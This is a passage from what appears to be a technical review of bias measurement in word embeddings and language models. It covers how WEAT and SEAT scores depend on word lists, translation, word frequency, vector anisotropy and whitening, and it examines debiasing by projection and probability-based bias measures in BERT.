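The type of word also matters. May and colleagues ran alternative versions of their tests that replaced first names with group terms, or the reverse, and the versions with names gave significant results more often. Sedoc and Ungar (2019), in *The Role of Protected Class Word Lists in Bias Identification*, found that in contextual embeddings, names and pronouns can give different "gender" directions, and that the direction sometimes represents something else, such as age.

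### Where the lists come from

Antoniak and Mimno (2021), in *Bad Seeds*, collected 178 word lists from 18 widely cited papers on measuring bias. Seven of the papers reused lists from earlier bias research, and six borrowed lists from the social sciences. Some lists contain words that make scores hard to interpret. WEAT's unpleasant words include "poverty", "jail" and "cancer", so a group may score as unpleasant because the training texts discuss its poverty, even if the writers don't dislike the group.

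Antoniak and Mimno measured whether two lists are distinct enough to compare by ranking the whole vocabulary along the direction from one list's average vector to the other's. They then calculated how far apart the two lists' average ranks were, on a scale from 0 to 1. In vectors trained on Wikipedia articles, WEAT's career and family words scored 0.933. Two lists of common Black and White surnames scored 0.050, partly because names such as Harris and Robinson appear on both. A WEAT test with those surnames would probably give a small score whatever the vectors contained about race.

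They also compared six published lists of words for women by measuring how close each list was to the average of the unpleasant words. The results were similar across lists in vectors trained on reviews of romance novels, but varied widely in vectors trained on reviews of history and biography. Someone testing whether reviewers portray women more negatively in one genre than the other could therefore find a large difference or none, depending on the list. A permutation test wouldn't reveal this problem, because it only reshuffles the words already chosen.

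Du, Fang and Nguyen (2021), in *Assessing the Reliability of Word Embedding Gender Bias Measures*, report more reassuring results. They trained word2vec and GloVe vectors on three collections of text, 32 times each with different random starting values, and scored words against 23 gender pairs such as "father" and "mother". Most words kept similar scores across training runs, with agreement above 0.6 on the usual measure, where 1 is perfect. The lowest agreement was more common among rare words.

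They then checked whether the words in each WEAT list score consistently, using Cronbach's alpha. It is high if the gender pairs that make "algebra" look more male also make "geometry" look more male. Most lists reached 0.7, the usual minimum. The mathematics list scored high in vectors trained on a Reddit forum for science questions but low in those trained on one for history, so whether its eight words form a coherent group may depend on the training text.

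A high alpha does not rule out cancellation. Alpha measures whether the words' scores rise and fall together, not whether they lean the same way. If "algebra" always scored 0.1 higher than "numbers", alpha could be nearly perfect even if one word leaned male and the other female.

Agreement was much lower when Du and colleagues changed the scoring rule. They compared WEAT's difference in cosines with two other rules, one based on projection and one on a word's nearest neighbours. For individual words, the gender pairs that gave high scores mostly differed between the three rules, and the choice between word2vec and GloVe explained 43% of the variation in agreement between the rules. Across words, however, the scores from any two rules had correlations between 0.84 and 0.92. The rules therefore rank words in much the same order, and a near-zero score for a single word is less dependable than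 the pattern across many words.

### Translating the lists

Translating a test changes its words, even when the researcher wants to keep the test the same. Lauscher and Glavaš translated WEAT into six languages and had native speakers correct the translations. The table shows scores on the three gender tests for fastText vectors trained on each language's Wikipedia. Scores in brackets were not significant.

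| | Names, career and family | Mathematics and arts | Science and arts |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.83 | 1.30 | 1.30 |
| German | 1.59 | (0.46) | (0.05) |
| Spanish | 1.67 | 1.47 | 1.16 |
| Italian | 1.72 | 1.00 | (0.10) |
| Croatian | 1.83 | (0.72) | (0.13) |
| Russian | 1.87 | (0.59) | (0.37) |
| Turkish | 1.85 | −0.88 | 1.72 |

Lauscher and Glavaš take the low German scores as a sign that German texts are less biased. But German scored 1.59 on names and careers, and with such short lists the uncertainty ranges for 0.46 and 1.30 overlap widely. The Turkish scores for mathematics and science have opposite signs. Turkish uses the same pronoun for "he" and "she", so only five of the eight words in each gender list have distinct translations.

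The choice of algorithm changed the score even in English. On the names from the IAT, with vectors trained on English Wikipedia, GloVe scored 1.16, fastText −0.09 and a version of word2vec −0.28. All three used the same text and word lists, so the low scores cannot show that Wikipedia contains no racial association with these names.

In *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020) found several faults in the Spanish lists they needed for a study of hate-speech filters. The translators had kept names such as Amy, which are uncommon in Spanish and sound upper-class. They had also translated "firearms" as "arma de fuego", which is correct but unusual, and which has no vector of its own because it is three words long.

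Grammatical gender was a more serious problem. Words that share a grammatical gender tend to have similar vectors, and nearly all the Spanish nouns for mathematics, science and the arts are feminine, such as "ciencia" (science) and "novela" (novel). Lauscher and Glavaš had included both the masculine and feminine forms of words that have them, but "ciencia" has only one form. If the science list has more feminine nouns than the arts list, grammar can hide a stereotype that links science with men. If it has fewer, grammar can make one appear where there is none.

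Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues replaced many of the nouns with words that have masculine and feminine forms, such as "científico" and "científica" (scientific). This mostly works, but "física" is both the feminine form of "physicist" and the word for physics.

Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues also wrote a new test for bias against migrants, since none existed. It compares names such as Agustina and Joaquín with names such as Britney and Brayan. The names come from a study in which 40 people judged how prestigious each name sounded, so the test uses social class as a stand-in for migration. A low score would therefore be better evidence about class bias than about bias against migrants.

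### Groups and stereotypes the ten tests leave out

Two of the ten original tests are positive controls, and the other eight deal only with race, gender, disease and age. None covers religion, nationality, migration, sexual orientation, social class, caste, or disability other than illness. The tests also leave out Asian, Latino and Indigenous people, and people who are neither men nor women.

Even for the groups they include, the tests cover few stereotypes. The race tests measure only pleasantness, so they don't directly measure whether a model links African American names with crime or low intelligence. The gender tests cover careers, mathematics and science but not leadership, emotion or physical strength. The disease test compares how strongly a model links mental and physical illness with being temporary or permanent, but it doesn't measure whether the model links people who have a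 mental illness with danger.

Coverage is narrower still outside English. Lauscher and Glavaš dropped the tests on race and age for the other six languages because most of the American names had no vectors, which left the two controls, the three gender tests and the disease test. Researchers have since written lists for some of the missing groups. For example, the religion lists that Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak used pair "muslim" and "quran" with "violent" and "terrorist". A model could have this association and still score zero on all ten original tests.

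## Cosine similarity, word frequency and uneven vector spaces

Better word lists would not help if cosine similarity were a poor measure of how closely two words are related. How often the words appear in the training text and how unevenly a model spreads its vectors can each distort cosine similarity, hiding an association or making one appear where there is none.

### Why a neutral word can have a nonzero score

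Frequent words tend to have longer vectors, and cosine similarity divides by length to correct for this. Ethayarajh and colleagues prove that in word2vec this correction creates another frequency effect.

Take one attribute word on each side, a and b, so that the word association of w is cos(w, a) − cos(w, b). Word2vec in effect compresses a table of co-occurrences. The entry for w and a is the logarithm of how much more often they appear together than their separate frequencies predict, minus a constant. Ethayarajh and colleagues count w as neutral if its entries for a and b are equal. If the vectors reproduce the table perfectly, the dot product of two vectors is proportional to their entry, so a neutral word has w · a = w · b. Its word association is then

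s(w, a, b) = (w · a / |w|) × (1/|a| − 1/|b|)

Unless w · a is zero, a neutral word scores zero only if the vectors for a and b have the same length. Earlier research found that the square of a vector's length rises linearly with the logarithm of the word's frequency, so a and b must be equally common. The same argument applies to GloVe, which compresses a similar table.

The table shows what this means for a w of length 1, an a of length 3 and a rarer b of length 2.5.

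| | w · a | w · b | cos(w, a) | cos(w, b) | s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral word | 1.2 | 1.2 | 0.40 | 0.48 | −0.08 |
| Word that favours a | 1.2 | 1.0 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0 |

The neutral word appears to favour b. The other word isn't neutral but scores exactly zero. If the dot products equal the table entries, the other word is about 22% more likely to appear near an occurrence of a than near an occurrence of b, because e^0.2 is about 1.22. The frequency effect can therefore hide bias as well as exaggerate it.

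How much the effect size d is distorted also depends on the target words. A shift that both target lists share cancels out, but the shifts differ if the words in X are also more common than those in Y. This is a particular concern for the tests on names, because pleasant words are more common than unpleasant ones and many of the African American names are rare.

Ethayarajh and colleagues think the problem often goes unnoticed in gender tests because pairs such as "man" and "woman" are about equally common. Paired pronouns can differ much more in frequency. In the English Wikipedia, "he" appears 11.8 million times and "she" 3.5 million, while "his" appears 9.6 million times and "hers" only 5,706. All four words are in WEAT's gender lists.

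### Bias in shuffled text

Those counts come from Valentini, Fernandez Slezak and colleagues (2023), who tested the frequency effect directly in *The Undesirable Dependence on Frequency of Gender Bias Metrics*. They made five copies of Wikipedia with all the words in random order. Each word kept its frequency but lost its context, so no word had a real association with either gender. They then trained word2vec and GloVe on the shuffled text and subtracted each word's mean cosine with WEAT's male terms from its mean cosine with the female terms.

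The scores still depended on frequency. With both algorithms, common words leaned male, and the effect was large for words that appeared more than about 10,000 times. Rare words leaned female with GloVe and slightly male with word2vec. The proof assumes perfect vectors and doesn't predict this exact pattern. The experiment doesn't rely on that assumption, and it shows that these algorithms can produce a gender score from frequency alone.

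In ordinary text, a common word used mostly about women could therefore score near zero, because the frequency effect pulls it towards the male terms. Valentini and colleagues compared the cosine scores with a simpler measure, the logarithm of how much more likely a word is to appear near female terms than near male ones. This measure leaned slightly male at every frequency but showed no clear trend. However, it counts only words that appear together, so it misses associations that show up through shared neighbours.

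### Regional prejudice or rare names?

Frequency can also mislead researchers who compare scores from different texts. Van Loon, Giorgi and colleagues (2022), in *Negative Associations in Word Embeddings Predict Anti-black Bias across Regions*, used 1.12 billion tweets from 214 US metropolitan areas. They trained a word2vec model on a sample from all the areas, then continued the training separately on 500,000 tweets from each one. They ran WEAT on each area's vectors, using European American and African American names and pleasant and unpleasant words. They repeated this five times and averaged the results.

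They then compared the WEAT scores with five regional measures. The table gives standardised regression coefficients; those in the first column are ordinary correlations. An asterisk marks p below 0.05.

| Regional measure | No controls | Poverty, education, population and region | Share of Black residents | Relative frequency of Black names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Implicit bias (race IAT) | 0.23* | 0.22* | 0.12* | 0.06 |
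| Explicit preference for White people | 0.23* | 0.14* | 0.16* | 0.10 |
| Racial resentment among White residents | −0.19* | −0.10* | −0.09 | −0.05 |
| Their opposition to affirmative action | −0.23* | −0.18* | −0.12 | −0.08 |
| Residential segregation | −0.19* | −0.12* | −0.12 | −0.12 |

When van Loon and colleagues controlled for how often Black names appeared in the tweets, none of the links between WEAT scores and regional prejudice was significant. Their explanation is that word2vec tends to place rare words near other rare words, and unpleasant words are rarer than pleasant ones. Where few Black people live, Black names are rare on Twitter and end up nearer the unpleasant words. The first two rows and columns of the table, read alone, could therefore wrongly suggest that WEAT detects regional prejudice, even after allowing for poverty and education.

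The negative signs support this explanation. Areas where White residents expressed more racial resentment had lower WEAT scores, which makes little sense if the score measures hostility in the text. An area could get a low score because its residents mention Black people often, whatever they say about them.

The table doesn't establish van Loon and colleagues' stronger claim that the bias WEAT detected is a complete artefact of the method. With 214 areas, a correlation has a margin of error of roughly ±0.13, so a weak link with attitudes may remain. The coefficient for segregation is −0.12 in each of the last three columns, and only its significance changes. The study doesn't prove that name frequency fully explains the scores, but it gives good reason to distrust comparisons between texts that mention a group at different rates.

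### Crowded directions

Anisotropy is the uneven spread of vectors over directions. If a model with hundreds of dimensions spread its vectors evenly, two random vectors would have a cosine close to zero. Ono and colleagues found an average cosine between 2,000 random vectors of 0.059 in word2vec, 0.821 in BERT and 0.997 in GPT-2. Almost any two words in GPT-2's final layer look nearly identical by this measure.

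The effect size d stays the same if every cosine rises by the same amount or if all the differences between cosines shrink in proportion, so a high average cosine does not by itself make d small. The greater danger is that a few directions vary so much that they outweigh the rest.

GPT-2 has such directions. Wolfe and Caliskan (2022) found in *VAST* that 8 of the 768 numbers in a final-layer vector account for more than 80% of its length. Parupudi (2026) found in *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings* that one of the 768 numbers accounts for 41% of the variance in GPT-2's vectors.

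Parupudi compared cosine with 18 other similarity measures on 19 models, checking each against human judgements of sentence similarity. Some alternatives use only the rank order of the numbers in a vector, so one huge number cannot dominate. These did clearly better than cosine in models whose vectors crowd into similar directions, and no better in the others. Their advantage correlated at 0.95 with the share of variance in the largest single dimension and at 0.69 with the average cosine between random pairs. This fits the arithmetic of WEAT, which cancels a component that all words share but not a dominant direction that varies between words.

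### Whitening step by step

Whitening rescales a set of vectors so that they vary equally in every direction. Ono and colleagues propose a four-step procedure that whitens the vectors before running WEAT.

1. Collect up to 100,000 vectors from the model, using Wikipedia text for contextual models and the vocabulary for static ones. Calculate their mean μ and their covariance matrix Σ, which records how much the vectors vary in each direction.
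2. Subtract μ from the vector of every test word.
3. Find the directions along which the sample varies independently, and divide each test vector's component in each direction by the standard deviation there. This shrinks the dominant directions and stretches the weak ones.
4. Rotate the vectors back towards their original positions and run WEAT as usual.

In symbols, a vector x becomes Σ^(−1/2)(x − μ). Ono and colleagues first add 0.001 to the variance in each direction to avoid dividing by numbers close to zero. Whitening with the rotation in the last step is called zero-phase component analysis (ZCA) whitening. The rotation keeps the new vectors as close as possible to the old ones, but doesn't affect WEAT because it doesn't change the cosines.

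An invented example shows why the third step matters. Each vector has three numbers. The first is 10 for every word, the second is unrelated to pleasantness, and the third measures pleasantness. In the large sample, the second and third numbers both average 0, with standard deviations of 4 and 1 respectively.

| | love | poison | rose | wasp | s(rose) | s(wasp) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | (10, 2, 1) | (10, −2, −1) | (10, −2, 1) | (10, 2, −1) | −0.06 | 0.06 |
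| Mean subtracted | (0, 2, 1) | (0, −2, −1) | (0, −2, 1) | (0, 2, −1) | −1.2 | 1.2 |
| Also rescaled | (0, 0.5, 1) | (0, −0.5, −1) | (0, −0.5, 1) | (0, 0.5, −1) | 1.2 | −1.2 |

In the raw vectors, all the cosines are above 0.9, and "rose" is closer to "poison" than to "love". Subtracting the mean makes the cosines smaller but leaves the order wrong, because "rose" and "poison" still share a large second number. Only rescaling gives the pleasantness number enough weight to make "rose" closer to "love" than to "poison".

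### Seventy tests before and after

Ono and colleagues ran the ten original tests on seven models, before and after whitening. Two of the models, from the SimCSE project, had extra training that pushes the vectors of different sentences apart. For the contextual models, they averaged each word's final-layer vectors over up to 20 Wikipedia sentences. The table gives effect sizes for four of the models, with brackets around scores that were not significant at the 5% level.

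| Test | GPT-2 | BERT | word2vec | SimCSE-RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers / insects | (0.25) → 1.13 | 0.69 → 1.10 | 1.54 → 1.32 | 1.23 → 1.23 |
| Instruments / weapons | (−0.87) → 1.05 | (0.34) → 1.11 | 1.63 → 1.03 | 1.47 → (0.15) |
| Names from the IAT, race | 1.24 → 0.57 | 0.55 → (−0.30) | 0.67 → (0.22) | 0.73 → 0.93 |
| Names from the hiring study, race | 0.94 → (−0.33) | 1.19 → (0.31) | 1.31 → 0.78 | 0.86 → 1.07 |
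| The same names, shorter attribute lists | 0.91 → (−0.27) | 1.18 → (0.41) | 1.31 → 0.78 | 0.65 → 1.04 |
| Gender, career and family | (0.30) → (0.59) | 0.99 → 1.21 | 1.89 → 1.81 | 1.61 → 0.99 |
| Gender, mathematics and arts | (−0.58) → (0.69) | 1.54 → 1.51 | 0.97 → (0.09) | (0.10) → (0.52) |
| Gender, science and arts | (−0.54) → (0.81) | (0.48) → 1.15 | 1.14 → (0.59) | (0.00) → (0.70) |
| Mental / physical disease | (−0.01) → 1.55 | (0.92) → (0.83) | 1.38 → 1.14 | 1.12 → (−0.78) |
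| Young / old people's names | 1.25 → 1.15 | 1.45 → 1.00 | (0.72) → (0.33) | (0.49) → 0.92 |

Across the seven models, 12 of the 70 results lost significance after whitening and 10 gained it. GPT-2's score on the disease test is the clearest case of a small score that may miss an association. It rose from −0.01 before whitening to 1.55 afterwards (p = 0.001), similar to the 1.38 that Caliskan and colleagues found in GloVe.

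With 25 words in each list, the score of −0.87 for instruments and weapons is about three standard deviations below the score expected by chance. Taken literally, it means GPT-2 associates weapons with pleasantness. It looks like a null result only because the permutation test is one-sided.

The average cosine poorly predicted which models' results would change. RoBERTa, with an average of 0.954, had one result that crossed the significance threshold, while word2vec, with an average of 0.059, had three.

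### What a failed positive control means

A null result on race means little when the same vectors fail a positive control such as the flower test, as happened with BERT's single-word scores in the SEAT study. One reason is that the main race tests use the same 25 pleasant and 25 unpleasant words as the flower test. If those words don't define a direction that separates "rose" from "wasp", there is little reason to expect them to show how the model represents names.

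GPT-2's raw vectors fail this control, with a score of 0.25 and a p-value of 0.19. This makes GPT-2's score of 1.24 on race hard to interpret, and we would have learned almost nothing from a race score near zero. The direction from unpleasant to pleasant words separates the two groups of names but not flowers from insects, so it may represent something other than pleasantness, such as word frequency. After whitening, GPT-2 passes both controls, and only one of its three race scores remains significant.

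Passing one control isn't always enough. The raw vectors from BERT and RoBERTa passed the flower test but failed the weapons test. A pass also doesn't guarantee that the test could detect a weaker association or one involving rare names. And a flower test can't check the gender lists, because it uses different attribute words. A suitable control for those lists would compare words that are male by definition, such as "uncle" and "king", with words that are female by definition, such as "aunt" and "queen".

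Wolfe and Caliskan built a more demanding control from words that people had rated for pleasantness. Their main list has 399 words, which college students rated from 1 to 5. They put each word into the sentence "This is [word]", measured its association with WEAT's pleasant and unpleasant words, and compared the results with the ratings. This is more informative than a pass or fail on a flower test because it measures how closely the associations follow human ratings across many words.

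In GPT-2's final layer, the correlation with the ratings was 0.32. It rose to 0.76 when Wolfe and Caliskan subtracted the mean and removed the eight directions with the most variance. Eight of the ten WEAT effects then became more stereotypical. In the eighth of GPT-2's twelve layers, the correlation reached 0.87 after they removed only two directions. A test on the final layer may therefore produce a low score even when associations are easy to find a few layers earlier.

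### Is the whitened score the right one?

To whiten the embeddings, Ono and colleagues estimated the mean and covariance from one collection of text and used one value for the small number they add to each variance. They acknowledge that other choices might give different scores. Whitening also stretches the weak directions, which is risky if those directions contain mostly noise.

The table shows how well cosine similarity correlates with human similarity ratings before and after whitening, to test whether whitening improves cosine as a measure of meaning. The ratings come from WordSim-353, which covers pairs of words, and STS-B, which covers pairs of sentences.

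| Model | Average cosine before whitening | Word pairs | Sentence pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| word2vec | 0.059 | 0.686 → 0.661 | 0.707 → 0.684 |
| GloVe | 0.192 | 0.477 → 0.586 | 0.560 → 0.599 |
| SimCSE-BERT | 0.386 | 0.718 → 0.734 | 0.840 → 0.786 |
| SimCSE-RoBERTa | 0.475 | 0.536 → 0.532 | 0.845 → 0.811 |
| BERT | 0.821 | 0.560 → 0.658 | 0.633 → 0.578 |
| RoBERTa | 0.954 | 0.446 → 0.559 | 0.650 → 0.648 |
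| GPT-2 | 0.997 | 0.263 → 0.620 | 0.428 → 0.596 |

The case for whitening is strong for GPT-2, whose cosines barely matched human judgements of words before whitening and matched them reasonably well afterwards. Whitening brought no clear gain on word pairs for word2vec and the two SimCSE models, and a small loss on sentence pairs. BERT improved on words but got worse on sentences, which is a reason to be cautious about whitening the sentence vectors that SEAT uses.

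Whitening doesn't always improve results on the controls either. SimCSE-RoBERTa's raw vectors showed a clear difference between instruments and weapons, but the score fell from 1.47 to 0.15 after whitening. Word2vec's score for mathematics and the arts fell from 0.97 to 0.09, even though its vectors were already the most evenly spread. Whitening may have removed a real association there, so a near-zero score after whitening isn't necessarily more trustworthy than one before it.

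The race results also contradict any simple claim that uneven spaces make WEAT scores too low. Of the 21 race scores, 13 fell after whitening, and 8 of the 12 results that lost significance came from race tests. Ono and colleagues say the mechanism is unclear. Word frequency may be part of it, because earlier research on static vectors found that some dominant directions correlate with how common a word is. Whitening shrinks those directions, so it could remove some of the artefact that van Loon and colleagues describe. No one has tested this on these results, and whitening could equally have weakened a real racial association.

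All three race effects fell in the whitening study, but at least one must have grown in Wolfe and Caliskan's GPT-2 results, since eight of their ten effects grew. Wolfe and Caliskan removed a few directions completely, whereas whitening rescales all of them, and the two studies also used different sentences. Wolfe and Caliskan also report that some effects, especially those for names, change with the number of directions removed.

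They found that the directions they removed carry information about sentence structure that helps GPT-2 predict the next word. Removing these directions makes it easier to measure what single words mean, but the resulting vectors are no longer the ones the model uses.

Ono and colleagues recommend reporting the raw and whitened scores together, and warn against citing only the results that lost significance as evidence that models are less biased. If the two scores agree and the controls pass in both versions, the uneven space is probably not responsible for the result. If they disagree, as they do for GPT-2 on the disease test, neither score is conclusive on its own. The multilevel test from Wolfe and colleagues can help diagnose the problem because it reports the average cosines behind d. If those averages are all close to 1, the space is probably uneven.

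### Current embedding models

Many newer models have less crowded vectors than GPT-2 and BERT. Of Parupudi's 19 models, 10 had well-spread vectors, including nearly all of those trained specifically for comparing texts. Plain language models such as Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B mostly had uneven vectors. Two exceptions were E5-Mistral, which was trained for comparing texts but had uneven vectors, and multilingual BERT, a plain language model with well-spread ones. Measuring a model's vectors is therefore safer than relying on how it was trained.

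Removing the ten most dominant directions raised cosine's average correlation with human judgements from 0.324 to 0.417 in the uneven models. Removing ten random directions had almost no effect. In the well-spread models, removing the dominant directions lowered the correlation by 0.014, because those directions contained useful information. *Redundancy, Isotropy, and Intrinsic Dimensionality of Prompt-based Text Embeddings* (2025) likewise concludes that the best degree of evenness depends on the task, and that recent embedding models vary it accordingly. Routinely whitening every model would therefore be a mistake.

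WEAT can find strong associations in current embedding models without whitening. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) applied it to Gemma-embedding and Qwen3-embedding, using 20 job postings with stereotypically masculine, "agentic" language and 20 with stereotypically feminine, "communal" language. The agentic postings were closer to male terms, with effect sizes between 1.01 and 1.45. Because the test can detect gender associations in these two models, a low score from them on a similar gender test would be more informative than one from GPT-2's raw vectors.

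Results for skin tone are harder to interpret. *Digital Skin, Digital Bias* (2026) used WEAT to compare emoji with lighter and darker skin in several recent models. Some models associated lighter skin with the more positive attribute lists, while Gemma and Llama associated darker skin with them. The reversal in those two models may be real, but it could also come from the geometry of their vectors. In GPT-2's raw vectors, weapons appeared to have more positive associations than musical instruments, and whitening reversed that result. An unexpected reversal therefore calls for a positive control on the same vectors.

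## Bias that other measurements find in the same vectors

The low scores discussed so far have mostly resulted from short lists, awkward words or uneven vectors. In debiasing, researchers deliberately lower the score by removing the association that WEAT measures. They can then test directly what a low score means by looking for bias in other ways.

### Subtracting the gender direction

The best-known debiasing method comes from *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* (2016), by Tolga Bolukbasi and four colleagues. They took ten pairs of words such as "she" and "he", subtracted one vector in each pair from the other, and used principal component analysis to find the main direction of these differences. Call that direction g and scale it to length 1. Every word that isn't gendered by definition then loses its component along g:

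w′ = w − (w · g) g

They also adjusted the gendered pairs so that a neutral word such as "nurse" is equally close to both words in a pair.

This invented example shows the bias that debiasing can leave behind. Each vector has three numbers, and the first is its component along the gender direction, with "he" at (1, 0, 0) and "she" at (−1, 0, 0). "Nurse" is (−0.4, 0.8, 0.3), "receptionist" is (−0.4, 0.8, −0.3) and "captain" is (0.4, −0.8, 0.3). "Amy" is (−0.6, 0.6, 0.5) and "John" is (0.6, −0.6, 0.5). Debiasing sets the first number to zero for every word except "he" and "she". The table gives each word's cosine with "nurse".

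| | he | she | receptionist | captain | John | Amy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | −0.42 | 0.42 | 0.80 | −0.80 | −0.61 | 0.94 |
| After | 0 | 0 | 0.75 | −0.75 | −0.49 | 0.94 |

The word association of "nurse" is now exactly zero with "he" and "she" as attribute words, but it is still large with "John" and "Amy". "Nurse" also remains close to "receptionist" and far from "captain", because the second number in each vector separates the jobs the same way the first did.

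### Clusters, classifiers and neighbours

In *Lipstick on a Pig*, Gonen and Goldberg (2019) looked for this pattern in two published sets of debiased vectors, Hard-Debiased and GN-GloVe. Bolukbasi and colleagues produced Hard-Debiased. GN-GloVe's developers changed GloVe's training so that gender information would collect in the last number of each vector, which users can then discard.

Gonen and Goldberg left out words that are gendered by definition, such as "mother". They measured how far every other word leaned male or female in ordinary vectors, using its component along the difference between the vectors for "he" and "she". Then they checked whether they could still detect that lean in the debiased vectors.

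In the first experiment, they took the 500 words that had leaned most male and the 500 most female, and used the k-means algorithm to split the 1,000 vectors into two clusters by closeness alone. In the second, they trained a classifier on 1,000 strongly leaning words and used it to predict which way 4,000 others had leaned. They also counted how many of a word's nearest neighbours had leaned male, and correlated this count with the word's own former lean.

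| Measurement | Hard-Debiased, before → after | GN-GloVe, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Clusters that match the former lean | 99.9% → 92.5% | 100% → 85.6% |
| Classifier accuracy | 98.25% → 88.88% | 98.65% → 96.53% |
| Correlation with neighbours | 0.741 → 0.686 | 0.773 → 0.736 |
| The same, for professions only | 0.747 → 0.606 | 0.820 → 0.792 |

Guessing would give about 50% in the first two rows. "Nurse" was no longer closer to explicitly female words than to explicitly male ones, but it was still close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher".

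Gonen and Goldberg also reran WEAT's three gender tests. The tests for mathematics and science normally use words such as "girl" and "her". Because the debiasing methods handle those words well, Gonen and Goldberg replaced them with first names, which the career test already uses. For careers, mathematics and science, the p-values were 0, 0.00016 and 0.047 with Hard-Debiased, and 0.00008, 0.0003 and 0.006 with GN-GloVe. All six are significant at the 5% level, so whether these vectors pass WEAT depends on whether the test represents gender with words like "girl" and "her" or with names. Gonen and Goldberg give no effect sizes or earlier p-values for these tests, so we know that an association remained but not how much it had weakened.

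The clusters are harder to interpret than the accuracy figures suggest, because an algorithm could separate many of the words by topic, with sport on one side and clothing and family on the other. The male-leaning words include "rookie", "teammates" and "training camp", and the female-leaning ones include "petite", "sew" and "breastfeeding". Bolukbasi and colleagues wanted to keep words within a topic, such as football or fashion, close to each other while reducing gender associations among neutral words. These two aims conflict if most football words lean male.

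Clustering can miss associations too. *Mitigating Gender Bias in Contextual Word Embeddings* (Yarrabelly, Damodaran and Su, 2024) repeated the experiment with 91 stereotyped professions and vectors trained on a much smaller text. The clusters matched the stereotypes only 58.0% of the time before debiasing by projection and 58.3% after. A method that barely detects the stereotypes in untreated vectors can't show that debiasing removed them, so clustering needs a positive control as much as WEAT does.

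### What projection guarantees

Ethayarajh and colleagues prove that projection does remove one kind of bias completely. The proof extends the definition of a neutral word from the section on frequency to a set S of word pairs (f, m), such as "woman" and "man". If M(w, f) is the entry for w and f in the co-occurrence table that the vectors compress, then w is unbiased with respect to S when

M(w, f) = M(w, m) for every pair (f, m) in S

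Suppose the vectors reproduce the table perfectly. Then, for some constant λ,

M(w, f) − M(w, m) = λ w · (f − m)

Subtracting from w its components along all the differences f − m leaves a vector at right angles to each difference, so the right-hand side is zero for every pair. This is equivalent to training on a text in which w has the same link to "woman" as to "man".

Real vectors don't fully meet the theorem's conditions. Compression loses some information, so the vectors never reproduce the table perfectly. The method must also subtract every difference, not just their main direction, and must not scale the vectors to length 1 first. Bolukbasi and colleagues used the main direction and recommended scaling, so the theorem doesn't strictly cover their vectors. The theorem also concerns dot products rather than the cosines WEAT uses, so the frequency effect described earlier can still give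 an unbiased word a nonzero WEAT score.

Ethayarajh and colleagues reply to Gonen and Goldberg that the guarantee covers only the pairs in S. Removing the difference between "man" and "woman" does not guarantee removing the difference between "policeman" and "policewoman", which may point in another direction. They suggest that this is why words still cluster after debiasing with a handful of pairs. Both papers accept that this clustering remains after projection, though they disagree about how good projection is.

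Researchers also have to decide which words to debias, because this definition treats "queen" as no less biased than "nurse". Bolukbasi and colleagues used a classifier to extend a hand-made list of words to leave alone, but the extended list included "wolf cub" and missed "godfather". Ethayarajh and colleagues tested which strongly gendered analogies survived debiasing. Only 16.5% of the appropriate ones, such as "man is to woman as king is to queen", survived, compared with 80.0% of the stereotyped ones, such as those pairing "doctor" with "nurse". Their proposed rule for choosing the words kept 94.9% of the appropriate analogies and 36.7% of the stereotyped ones.

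### When the measure becomes the target

In ordinary vectors, a word's component along the gender direction is a useful indicator of the lean of the word's neighbours, with a correlation above 0.7 in the table above. The two are correlated because writing about women and men affects many things in a word's vector at once. Projection changes the component but leaves most of these other things unchanged, so the component becomes a poor indicator of them.

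Choosing a method's settings by their effect on the score can cause the same problem, even if the method doesn't explicitly target the measure. Yifei, Ungar and Sedoc (2022), in *Conceptor-Aided Debiasing of Large Language Models*, used a softer form of projection that shrinks the gender directions instead of deleting them. They tried several source texts, word lists and ways of removing unusual words, and compared the results on SEAT. BERT's average effect size fell from 0.620 to between 0.35 and 0.40 with most settings for one of the texts, and to 0.311 with the best. Some of that last improvement may come from picking the lowest of many scores. Testing the chosen settings on words not used to choose them would show how much.

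### Word probabilities in BERT

Other measurements can also find associations in models that nobody has debiased. Kurita, Vyas and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring Bias in Contextualized Word Representations*, used BERT's own training task, filling in missing words. They take a sentence such as "___ is a programmer" and record the probability BERT gives to "he". They then hide "programmer" as well and record the probability again, because BERT may favour "he" in any sentence of this form. The association is

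log (probability of "he" with "programmer" visible / probability of "he" with both words hidden)

The bias score is this value for "he" minus the same value for "she". Suppose the probabilities of "he" and "she" are 0.60 and 0.15 with "programmer" visible, and 0.40 and 0.20 with it hidden. The score is log(1.5) − log(0.75), or 0.69, so "programmer" doubles the odds of "he" over "she".

Kurita and colleagues ran five WEAT tests with cosines and with these probabilities. An asterisk marks effect sizes with p below 0.01.

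| Test | Cosines, GloVe | Cosines, BERT | Probabilities, BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers / insects, pleasantness | 1.54* | 0.67 | 0.87* |
| European / African American, pleasantness | 1.01 | 1.00 | 0.89* |
| Gender, career and family | 1.81* | 0.50 | 1.13* |
| Gender, mathematics and arts | 1.06 | 0.68 | 0.85* |
| Gender, science and arts | 1.25* | 0.88 | 0.96* |

They conclude that WEAT is not an effective measure of bias in BERT, or that researchers need better ways of extracting its vectors. But none of the cosine scores for BERT is close to zero, and the one for race is higher than the score from probabilities. The results differ most in statistical significance, which the two tests had unequal chances of reaching. Only five of the African American names were in BERT's vocabulary, so the cosine test had very few words to regroup. The probability test used "black" and "white" instead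 of names and regrouped the longer lists of pleasant and unpleasant words. The table is good evidence that BERT has these associations, but weaker evidence that probabilities are the better measure.

Probabilities also have a problem with the neutral point. Kurita and colleagues found that 80.0% of a list of positive traits and 78.9% of a list of negative traits were more strongly associated with "he" than with "she". Much of this may be a general lean towards "he" that the correction didn't remove. The method also needs a model that fills in blanks, whereas cosine scores work for any kind of embedding, as Schröder and colleagues point out.

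### SEAT beside other benchmarks

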